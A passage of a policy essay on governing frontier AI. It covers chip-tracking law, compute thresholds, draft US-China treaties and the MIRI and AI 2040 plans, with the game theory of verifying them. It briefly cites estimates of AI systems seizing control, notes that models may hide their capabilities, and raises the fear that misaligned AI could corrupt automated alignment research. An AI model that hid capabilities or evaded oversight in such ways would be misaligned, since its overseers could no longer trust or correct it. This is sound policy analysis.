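The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion. The Commerce Department could choose timed location checks, but it could also accept periodic inspections or companies' own statements about where their chips are.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version calls for "periodic" inspections without saying that they must be unannounced, and a company that knows the date can bring servers back in time for the count. The department would have up to a year to introduce the first mechanisms, rather than the 180 days in the original bill. It would then have up to two years to assess stronger ones and up to two more to require them, so a law enacted in December 2026 might not bring in the stronger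 mechanisms until December 2030.

The industry's main objection was that the technology might not work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him in private technical discussions that the company could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't answer requests for comment.

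The Megaspeed affair gave the bill a chance to pass. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, had persuaded Congress to remove a different chip measure from the annual defence bill. In early December 2026, senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about whether he had knowingly helped chips reach China. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that Congress was on track to pass the new defence bill within days, and that the House's final version included the Chip Security Act and two related measures. One of those two, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months.

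None of this would make an American developer test a model or fix a safeguard. The Chip Security Act covers exported chips, and most of the companies that worry safety researchers train their models in the United States. The Act could help indirectly. A developer has less reason to skip safety work if its foreign rivals can't easily get chips, and records of where chips are would help verify a treaty.

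### Mechanisms that could do more

Ansari rates 20 hardware-related mechanisms by how close they are to use. "Deployable" mechanisms already exist in some form, "near-term" ones need engineering but no new science, those that "require R&D" lack working prototypes, and "speculative" ones are only ideas. The table lists the main mechanisms in order of readiness.

| Mechanism | Readiness | What it controls or reveals | Could it enforce a safety rule? |
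|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Deployable | Who may buy chips | No |
| Cloud providers' records | Deployable | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Partly: they can expose an unreported training run |
| Location checks by software | Near-term | Where a chip is | No |
| Metering on the chip | Requires R&D | How many operations a chip has performed | Partly: it can show that a run crossed a threshold |
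| Attestation of workloads | Requires R&D | Which program ran, and on what data | Yes: it could prove that a developer ran a required test |
| Licences enforced by the chip | Requires R&D | Whether a chip may keep working | Yes: it could enforce an order to stop |
| Approval of each large run by several parties | Speculative | Whether training may begin | Yes, if the parties insist on safeguards |

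Cloud companies already record their customers' use of chips for billing. Software can also distinguish AI training from other work, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests on cooperative users. But if large training runs are rare, most of the jobs it flags can be false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are large training runs and the software misclassifies 5% of each kind. It will flag 95 of the training runs and 495 other jobs, so 84% of its alarms will be false. A developer can also hide a training run by splitting it across several providers. Training the language model BLOOM took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, which a developer could in theory have disguised as 58 jobs of 10^22 operations each. A company that owns its data centres has no outside provider to report it.

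Metering would count the operations on the chip itself. The H100 already has counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, and someone who controls the chip's low-level software might tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began in earnest in December 2026, secure metering would be widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Many researchers expect the most dangerous systems to arrive well before then.

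Attestation comes closest to what safety researchers need. A protected part of the chip produces a signed record of the program the chip ran, which a regulator can check without seeing the model or its training data. In principle, a developer could use this to prove that it ran a required safety test and got a given result. It might also be able to prove that no grader received a model's written reasoning, as the duty drafted earlier from OpenAI's experiment would require. But the existing version on the H100 works for single chips, while frontier training uses thousands at once. Attestation also doesn't show whether the test was any good.

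A chip that enforces its own licence would need a regulator's code to renew it regularly. In one RAND design, a chip whose licence expires falls to 1% of its normal performance. Another design spreads 10,000 small locks across the chip. At 40,000 transistors each, they would take up 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari thinks the locks would need more room if they also had to resist attackers who can measure the chip's power use. Of the mechanisms the table ranks near the top for power, only a licence could stop a defiant developer without anyone entering the building, though someone would still have to decide when to stop the developer.

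A simpler approach may be to audit how companies use the chips they have. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each developer log all its computing work and publish how much goes to serving customers, making models more capable, and other research. A law could then cap the share for capabilities. In one example, that share falls from 66% to 20%. They admit that a determined company could cheat the basic version, but estimate that extra measures would limit the error to about 6%.

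The categories are a weak point. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) notes that a cloud provider can tell training from ordinary use much more easily than anyone can tell safety research from capability research. Some work is both, and a company under a cap would have an incentive to call it safety. The approach also needs to cover more than the best-known companies, because the research group Epoch AI estimates that the leading frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute.

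### Compute thresholds

Many AI laws also use training compute to determine which developers they cover. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 applies above 10^26. Compute thresholds are useful because a developer can estimate the number before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends them as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, and recommends that regulators update them and combine them with other measures.

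On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026). California's filter may therefore be working badly. Public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high.

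Anthropic probably still counts as a frontier developer in California, and so still needs a safety framework, since "most" implies that at least one model exceeded 10^26 operations. But SB 53 requires published reports only on frontier models, and a model below that threshold isn't one. If Kaplan counted operations as the law does, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the law requires no report on most of the year's Claude models. Anthropic reports on its models under its own policy anyway, but it can change that policy. SB 53 wouldn't apply at all to a new company that never trained a model above the threshold, even if its models were as good as Claude and its revenue were in the billions.

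The EU is in a better position because its threshold is a tenth of California's. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls outside California's law but is at five times the European threshold. Kaplan didn't say how far below 10^26 the models were, so some could be below both thresholds. Researchers had earlier recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26, which now looks like a bad idea. The July text of the federal FRONTIER Act would make California's figure the minimum.

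Better methods will make the problem worse. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same capability. If a model takes *C* operations today, an equally capable one will take

*C* / 6^*n*

after *n* years. An ability that requires 10^26 operations now would need about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year, and would drop below the European threshold after about 15 months. To keep covering the same ability, a legislature would have to cut its threshold by five sixths every year.

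Other experts want thresholds to go up, because developers also keep using more compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models would exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028, which is a lot for an office with about 40 safety staff. Forecasts like this may be too high if, as Kaplan says, outsiders have been overestimating training compute. The two camps also disagree about which models the law should focus on. Supporters of a rising threshold want it to focus on the few most advanced models, while supporters of a falling one want it to focus on models that can, say, help design a pathogen, because that ability is still dangerous after newer models have overtaken it.

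Developers can also get around a threshold on purpose. A company could train a very large model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller one that stays under the limit. It could also let a model think for longer when answering, which improves results without adding training compute. Regulators mostly have to trust the training compute figures that developers report. Ansari found that neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent technical way to check them.

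### Revenue, spending or capability?

Revenue is easy to verify, and SB 53 already uses it to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a developer can build a dangerous model without selling anything.

Research spending is a better guide, since it covers experiments, staff and failed training runs as well as the final model. It would also catch a company that reached the frontier through clever methods instead of one huge run. But accountants can argue over what counts as AI research, a company can move costs to a partner, and a small team copying known methods may spend very little. FRONTIER would do much better at covering laboratories that sell nothing if passing either its revenue test or its spending test were enough.

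Legislators care about measured capability, but a developer learns it only after training, a model may hide it, and the evidence can be hard for outsiders to use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to establish how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had unusually good access and could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A law that imposed duties based on such a measurement would lead to long disputes about whether those duties applied.

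Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested a compromise in which companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss and don't cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss is a model's average error when it is trained to predict text, before reinforcement learning, and it falls as the model improves. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures in response, which is encouraging because companies rarely share them. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a developer could stay within the limit and still make its model far more capable in that later stage.

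A sensible law would probably have several triggers and apply to any company that met at least one. A developer that crossed a low compute threshold or spent heavily on research could be required to register and run tests, and any stricter duties could then depend on the test results. The regulator would need the power to raise or lower the compute threshold.

### Privacy, power and better algorithms

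Monitoring chips also means monitoring the people who use them. A cloud provider's records can reveal a customer's business plans, and a location system shows its operator where the world's AI data centres are. CSET proposes having a certified third party run the servers, which would address conflicts of interest but still create a valuable target for spies. Attestation protects privacy better because it can prove one fact without revealing the rest, but it is years away.

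Concentration of power is a harder problem. If every advanced chip needed a licence from the Commerce Department, which forced Anthropic's recall in June, an official could also halt a company's training and research, or cut off a hospital or foreign government that used the chips. Other countries will not want to buy hardware that the US government can switch off. Some researchers propose requiring a majority of several governments to approve any shutdown, but nobody has worked out the details. It seems wise to develop metering and attestation first and leave the off-switch until courts or other governments can restrain whoever controls it.

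Very tight export restrictions can also push a rival to develop its own chips faster, while very loose ones allow smuggling, according to a model Ansari cites. If China catches up in chipmaking, American rules on chip design will matter much less. The mechanisms that take longest to build may therefore be ready only when the United States and its allies can no longer require them. Developers are also learning to train models across many small sites. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model) this way over ordinary internet connections, though these are far smaller than frontier models.

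Better algorithms mainly undermine laws that count the operations behind a single model, and do much less harm to rules on how many chips a company has and how it uses them. A company may need fewer operations for its final training run but still use enormous numbers of chips to discover how to do it, to run thousands of AI researchers and to serve its customers. Kaplan's own article still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which suggests that some critics are wrong to conclude that governing compute is hopeless.

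## Draft treaties to limit the most advanced AI

A law in one country can slow that country's developers but not their foreign rivals. A government that expects those rivals to carry on has a reason not to pass the law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

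A country six months behind the leader might need more than six months to catch up if the leader pauses, because it learns a lot from the leader. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models such a country, which at first gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy and needs 12 months to catch up. In this model, a 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, almost as low as a joint pause of the same length (27%). But this assumes that whichever country finishes first can protect the world from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the lone pause only cuts the risk from 99% to 94%. These figures come from an invented scenario, but they suggest that a national rule can gain some time.

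### When each country prefers restraint

Gan gives each country a score for every outcome, based on its chance of survival, its share of control over the technology and its costs. A higher score is better, and the leader's score is listed first.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 and 2.5 | 0.6 and 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2 and 0.6 | 1.0 and 1.0 |

Without verification, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Advancing raises its payoff from 2.5 to 3.2 if its rival pauses, and from 0.6 to 1.0 if its rival advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

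Verification helps if a country that keeps its word can discover cheating in time and restart its own programme. The cheater then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If *q* is the chance of discovery in time, cheating is worse than complying when

*q* × 1.0 + (1 − *q*) × 3.2 < 2.5

This holds once *q* is above about 32%, so inspectors don't have to catch every cheat. The threat to restart is also believable, because restarting gives the honest country 1.0 and waiting gives it only 0.6.

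However, if the chance of discovery is 32%, a country that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of avoiding it. That might be tolerable for a treaty on missiles, but it is alarming if one secret project could kill everyone. Cutting the 68% to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country would pay for in Gan's example. Both countries will also still race if each expects the other to cheat.

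### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a draft treaty that would ban the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every intellectual task. The ban could last decades, under a coalition led by the United States and China. MIRI is a non-profit that thinks AI developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe.

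The draft prohibits any training run above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs are unrestricted. Because nobody can recall models that people have already downloaded, the draft also limits further training of models that existed before the treaty to 10^23 operations.

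Training DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, so the limit was below the frontier from the start. MIRI wanted a margin for better algorithms, but that margin shrinks fast. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a training run at the limit in November 2026 could match one that used 6 × 10^24 operations a year earlier, twice as many as DeepSeek-V3. The treaty's technical body could lower the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would expire after 30 days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep it.

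Countries would have 120 days to move every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into facilities open to inspection. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. A cluster just small enough to escape these rules would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so it would be of little use for a forbidden training run. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

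The paper admits that its restrictions on research are controversial and says such restrictions are normally a bad idea. It includes them because better algorithms would in time defeat a limit on computation, even at its own, slower estimate of a threefold improvement each year. Governments would enforce the restrictions by interviewing researchers, rewarding whistleblowers and using their intelligence services. The paper estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work, which would make enforcement easier. Enforcement still looks like the weakest part of the draft, because inspectors can't check what a mathematician is working on at home the way they can count chips.

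A country that discovers a forbidden run must report and stop it. If a government refuses to comply, the other members first use diplomacy and sanctions, and may then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. Countries outside the treaty face the same pressure, and members may not normally sell them AI chips.

Each country would also have to impose the limits on its own companies by law, as the United States did in 1998 after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. The U.S. Senate would have to approve a formal treaty by a two-thirds vote. Leaving the treaty could be much easier, since presidents have withdrawn from arms control treaties without asking Congress.

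### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for the forecast *AI 2027*, published a different plan, *AI 2040*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Ryan Greenblatt and four colleagues. It is a story about the years to 2040 in which the American government makes good choices and other countries behave realistically. The AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing.

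Instead, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains how it would work:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones. The authors expect to find 98.5% of them.
2. The chips go to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can see what the other is doing.
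3. Companies continue to train and sell models, but only up to a ceiling on capability. The two countries raise the ceiling together.
4. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it, when AI systems match the best human experts. They keep these systems in sealed data centres and put huge numbers of them to work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims people intend.
5. Around 2040, if they trust the results, they allow superintelligence.

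In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo adds that companies would have to publish how they train their models, though customers' conversations would stay private. He also wants the agreement to be reversible. If it collapsed, the two sides would destroy the data centres built since it began, so that neither could start a much faster race with the extra chips.

Rodriguez and Cox report that the scenario's writers give something like Plan A a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and that Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the scenario's writers see about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years, and objects that the scenario assumes the political change it needs. The objection is correct, but the scenario's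 writers say openly that they are describing what governments should do.

### How long to stop

| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| When does progress stop? | At once, below the level of today's best models | In the mid-2030s, at the level of top human experts |
| For how long? | Potentially decades | About five years, or longer if alignment remains unsolved |
| What may continue? | Use of existing models, small training runs, and approved uses such as self-driving cars and medicine | Training up to a rising ceiling, and use of very capable models throughout the economy |
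| What happens to research? | Governments restrict work that leads towards superintelligence | Companies publish their methods |
| Who decides when to resume? | A council on which the United States and China each have a veto | The two governments, by bargaining; the plan sets no voting rule |

The veto favours caution, since the limits stay in place until both countries agree to lift them. MIRI suggests waiting until alignment researchers have had years of success and experts agree that the methods work. Under Plan A, a country that wanted to resume would have to persuade or pressure the other.

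The two groups disagree mostly about whether the treaty or the technical problem will last longer. Alexander points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and that the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in 2026. If Plan A's agreement has a 48% chance of failing within ten years, and the yearly risk stays the same, it has about a 20% chance of lasting 25 years. This is a good argument for making quick use of the time the treaty provides.

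MIRI replies that nobody knows how hard alignment is, so five years might be too short. It also doubts that AI systems can safely do the research, because they might be misaligned. Plan A calls for guarding them closely and having AI systems from other companies and countries watch them, but MIRI calls relying on automated research "an irresponsible gamble". Kokotajlo doubts that people alone could solve alignment even in a decade. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one of its authors said that "Plan S", a much longer halt also described in the scenario, "might even be better than Plan A".

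### What inspectors can count

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, says that whether states can reach an agreement may depend on whether they can check each other's compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that a country account for all its large-scale AI computing. Inspectors would then have to check that the declared chips are used as the country says, and look for undeclared chips.

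*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that inspectors could count the declared chips and install cameras straight away. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the computing power that matters is in large data centres that countries could declare. He thinks the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add at most 1% to the price of a new data centre.

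Counting chips doesn't show whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Chips that record their own work could show this, but Ansari found that the mechanisms treaties need most are also the least mature. Until those mechanisms exist, inspectors would need more access to the buildings that house the chips, and governments would worry about spies. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness that proves compliance can also expose a country's weaknesses.

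### What a country can hide

Large data centres are easy to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate one with 10,000 H100 chips, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. Satellites can also detect heat from an undeclared site, but the heat from a small site may not stand out. According to Ansari, training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly as much as 120 American homes.

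Plan A accepts that a country might hide 1.5% of its chips, and calculates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That figure depends on how fast algorithms improve. If they improve sixfold each year, then after about 28 months the hidden chips could train a model that would have needed the country's entire stock at the start. If they improve threefold each year, this would take almost four years.

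Plan A's openness makes this worse, because a secret project could copy every published improvement. Plan A aims to slow progress in algorithms, and it predicts that the open projects, with nearly all the chips, would stay well ahead. That lead would help protect the world from a military surprise, but much less from an accident in a secret laboratory that had copied others' discoveries without their safeguards.

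A commenter on *AI 2040* proposed restricting advanced AI knowledge to vetted researchers, with Chinese officials present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another pointed out that if these researchers discovered a very efficient route to superintelligence, both governments would know it, and each could use it in secret.

### Why the task gets harder

Verification also gets harder if the number of chips keeps growing. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause. The follower gets no closer to the leader's level during the pause, but its extra chips would let it catch up sooner if it cheated. The leader would have less time to notice and respond, so inspectors would have to find violations faster, which costs more.

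In the example, the value of a verified agreement to each country is

*V* = 2.5 − 10.3 / *w*

where *w* is the number of months the follower would need to catch up. The last term is the cost of enough monitoring to deter cheating. An agreement is worth having only while *V* is above 1.0, the value of an open race.

| Months since the pause began | Months the follower needs to catch up | Value of the agreement |
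|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. If the leader needs a month to restart its programme, the limit falls to 14.8 months. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, the limit rises to 25.5 months, because cooperation becomes safer and so more valuable. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to at least 31.8 months, the longest period the model can assess, but Plan A's pause would last about 60 months.

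Closely matched rivals have even less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as many chips as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. At the basic cost of monitoring, that is too fast for an agreement to begin, but halving the cost would make one possible.

The payoffs and the cost of monitoring are invented, so the exact months mean little. Gan also treats the follower merely passing the paused leader as a serious loss. In the scenario, a leader that ignored the cheating and resumed on schedule would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. But the general result, that a treaty that lets chips accumulate needs better and better inspection, is plausible.

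The obvious remedy is to limit the chips too, and MIRI's draft lets the council cap yearly production of AI chips. Plan A's threat to destroy new data centres would make cheating less attractive, but cheaters could still use the extra chips until someone caught them. The threat also has to be believable. In Gan's example, if destroying the data centres left the honest country with less than 0.6, it would do better to tolerate the cheating, and the cheater would know that.

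### Enforcement between nuclear powers

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that Plan A says a lot about how two countries could destroy each other's computing power but almost nothing about how they would settle a dispute. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after release. American regulators think this is dangerous, but Chinese regulators disagree. The two presidents "bargain and threaten" until they agree on a ban.

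Agreements are supposed to replace such bargaining with rules. The essay also warns that a government might destroy its rival's data centres for reasons unrelated to safety, for example because its own economy depended less on data centres. No sign of dangerous AI is as clear as a missile on radar, and experts might disagree about whether there was any danger.

One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better procedure. The author thought openness and a mutual threat would already be much better than the present race. That may be so, but no government is likely to put its economy at a rival's mercy without knowing how the two would resolve a disagreement.

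MIRI's draft treaty has a process for settling disputes, but the treaty also has to work against a country that rejects the outcome. MIRI justifies strong measures by comparing a single superintelligence built outside the treaty to a mass nuclear exchange, and expects that countries could usually shut down data centres without much harm to people nearby. Using force might work against a small state, but attacking China or the United States could start the kind of war that arms control is meant to prevent, so ending the treaty is a more believable penalty for them.

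China might also decide it doesn't need an agreement. The LessWrong essay argues that China is unlikely to fall far behind, because it leads in batteries, robots and electricity, and the American lead in AI is only about eight months. The scenario's author conceded that this would weaken China's reasons to sign, but argued that it would strengthen America's.

### Lost benefits and concentrated power

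A halt would delay useful advances, including medicines that might save many lives. Scher and colleagues concede this but argue that these benefits don't justify even a 10% chance of extinction. People could still use existing models, and the treaty could exempt safe, specialised ones. Alexander's answer is more optimistic. In Plan A, the economy grows far faster than it does today even during the pause, because AI systems as good as the best human experts do much of the work.

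He also argues that waiting is dangerous, because nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen during a long halt, and safe superintelligence might have helped prevent it. This argument favours Plan A over a halt of several decades, but only if Plan A's AI systems remain under control.

Both plans give governments powers they could abuse. MIRI's draft puts two governments in charge of advanced AI everywhere and lets them monitor researchers. MIRI replies that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling the most powerful technology ever built. It suggests narrow powers and public reporting to limit abuse.

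Plan A would let governments see most of what people do with AI. According to the LessWrong essay, it caps AI use with guaranteed full privacy at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide, and allows the equivalent of up to 100 billion without that guarantee. If most businesses and political campaigns depend on AI by then, this would be an extraordinary amount of surveillance. The scenario's author replied that the plan would still work with much more private use. The author also accepted that the two governments might drop the privacy rules, but said other plans carry the same risk.

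AI companies would object to both plans. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, published on the companion website to a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that the companies should have no veto over a halt. A treaty would meet this demand because no company could cancel it.

### What governments have agreed so far

No treaty in force limits the training of frontier models. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, binds the states that ratify it. But it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit how advanced a system developers may build.

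In September 2025 more than 200 prominent figures, including several Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a non-binding statement urging governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. Governments had not done so by early December. Tens of thousands of people signed a separate non-binding statement that autumn calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it.

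On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). He cannot impose one, and his term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue it. In the United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), scientific advisers warned that companies' own reports are no substitute for outside checks.

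Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, have signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. They promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Call is therefore another voluntary pledge, without the two countries that matter most for a treaty.

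The United States and China have held talks on AI, but about much less than a halt. In November 2024 their presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no provision for inspections. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggested building on it with official talks about military AI, but noted that the two governments disagree about the UN's role and the values that rules should reflect. Unofficial talks have been steadier. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held 14 rounds on AI and security since 2019.

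Two months after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommended a deliberately modest approach it called "AI safety in parallel". The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to draw up joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare verification measures.

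Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He expects that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn so much from them. MIRI also proposes to build up to its treaty in stages, beginning with openness and confidence-building. Governments could start work on the monitoring equipment before they agree on any limits. Alexander estimates that preparation would take one or two years, so the work would have to begin by 2028 for an agreement in 2029.

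## The dispute over research, inside influence and political pressure

No AI law or treaty passes unless politicians want it, yet most people who work on AI safety do research or work inside AI companies. People in the field have long argued about whether more of them should turn to politics, and the debate intensified in 2026.

### Greenblatt's Plans A to D

In Plan A, the most ambitious of Ryan Greenblatt's four plans, countries reach a strong, enforced agreement and slow down together. In Plan B, the US government acts without China and uses its lead to spend more time on safety. In Plan C, the leading company does this alone. In Plan D, only a few people inside each company work on safety while the race continues. Greenblatt first put the chance of AI systems seizing control from people at about 7% under Plan A and 45% under Plan D. He later raised the Plan A figure to about 19%, so moving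 from Plan D to Plan A would cut the risk by 58% instead of 84%.

Greenblatt also co-wrote *AI 2040*, which keeps the letters but changes some definitions. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) collects the estimates published with *AI 2040*. The risk figures below follow from the estimates of Eli Lifland, another co-writer, who assumes that someone attempts each plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range across five of the writers.

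| Plan | What happens | Takeover risk | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A verified international slowdown | 28% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI programme and spends the extra lead on safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | The US slows its own companies by law, without sabotage | 55% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety, with no new law | 60% | 10–20% |
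| D | Companies race at nearly full speed and spend at least 1% of their resources on safety | 75% | 25–50% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, and the writers' estimates differ widely. Greenblatt puts the takeover risk under Plan C at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen put it at roughly 70%. Greenblatt's figure for Plan C is almost the same as his figure for Plan A. The two figures may rest on different assumptions, but anyone who accepted both would have little reason to think a treaty much safer than a careful leading company. Kokotajlo and Larsen think a treaty would be far safer.

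These estimates don't show which job someone should take. On Greenblatt's figures, shifting one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers overall risk by 0.26 points. He gives Plan D a 28% chance, so research that lowered the risk within Plan D by one point would lower overall risk by 0.28 points. The two changes reduce risk by about the same amount, and nobody has measured which is easier to achieve.

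### The case that political will is the bottleneck

The head of CeSIA, a French think tank, argued in mid-2026 that researchers already know of more good safeguards than companies will adopt, and that political will is lacking. On this view, campaigners build political will by moving policymakers, one at a time, through several levels of belief. A policymaker at level 0 has at least had a conversation about extreme AI risks. CeSIA's head reports that senior policymakers are typically below that level when a meeting starts.

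The same count found 40 members of the US Congress who had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, which put them at level 0 or 1. Only about three had reached level 3. The examples given are Senators Josh Hawley, Richard Blumenthal and Bernie Sanders, who have put forward bills. CeSIA's head estimates that the number of members discussing the subject doubles every five and a half months. At that rate, a majority of Congress would be discussing it within about 15 months. But the number has doubled only about three times in more than three years, from a handful in early 2023 to 40, so the estimated rate can describe only a recent burst.

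The field has few people to do this persuading. A 2025 count by an advocacy group found about 203 full-time researchers and 56 advocates in US AI governance, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. CeSIA's head wants at least one advocate per researcher, though CeSIA does advocacy itself and would benefit if funders agreed. With the same total staff, about 73 researchers would have to move into advocacy. That is a small enough number to test the idea, though some of them would presumably be bad at the work.

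Industry has far more access to officials than civil society does. Of 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society. Safety groups also sometimes avoid naming specific risks when they do reach officials. CeSIA declined to sign a joint submission by about ten organisations because it named none. The others feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole submission. Of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, about 7% raised loss of control and fewer than 1% raised human extinction or something comparable.

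Persuasion is slow even when campaigners speak plainly. Doorstep canvassing is one of the most effective methods known, yet studies found that a ten-minute conversation shifts attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. CeSIA's head concludes that policymakers need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people, though a sceptic could equally conclude that advocacy takes a lot of effort for a small effect.

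Aviation and nuclear power got many of their rules after accidents, but CeSIA's head argues that waiting for a disaster is not enough, because an accident leads to a law only if people already understand what it means. The attack on Hugging Face fits this view fairly well. It probably alarmed Congress more than years of meetings did, but Representatives Obernolte and Trahan could respond so quickly because they already had a draft.

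### Does safety research hold back careful companies?

Some advocates make the stronger claim that research without regulation can increase the danger. They expect careful companies to adopt each new safeguard and slow down, while reckless ones ignore it and take the lead.

1. **Companies with better models improve them faster.** This is plausible, because models now do much of the research. But leads have been hard to keep. *AI 2027* expected gaps of three to nine months between the leading companies, and Hamamoto reports that they turned out closer to zero to two.
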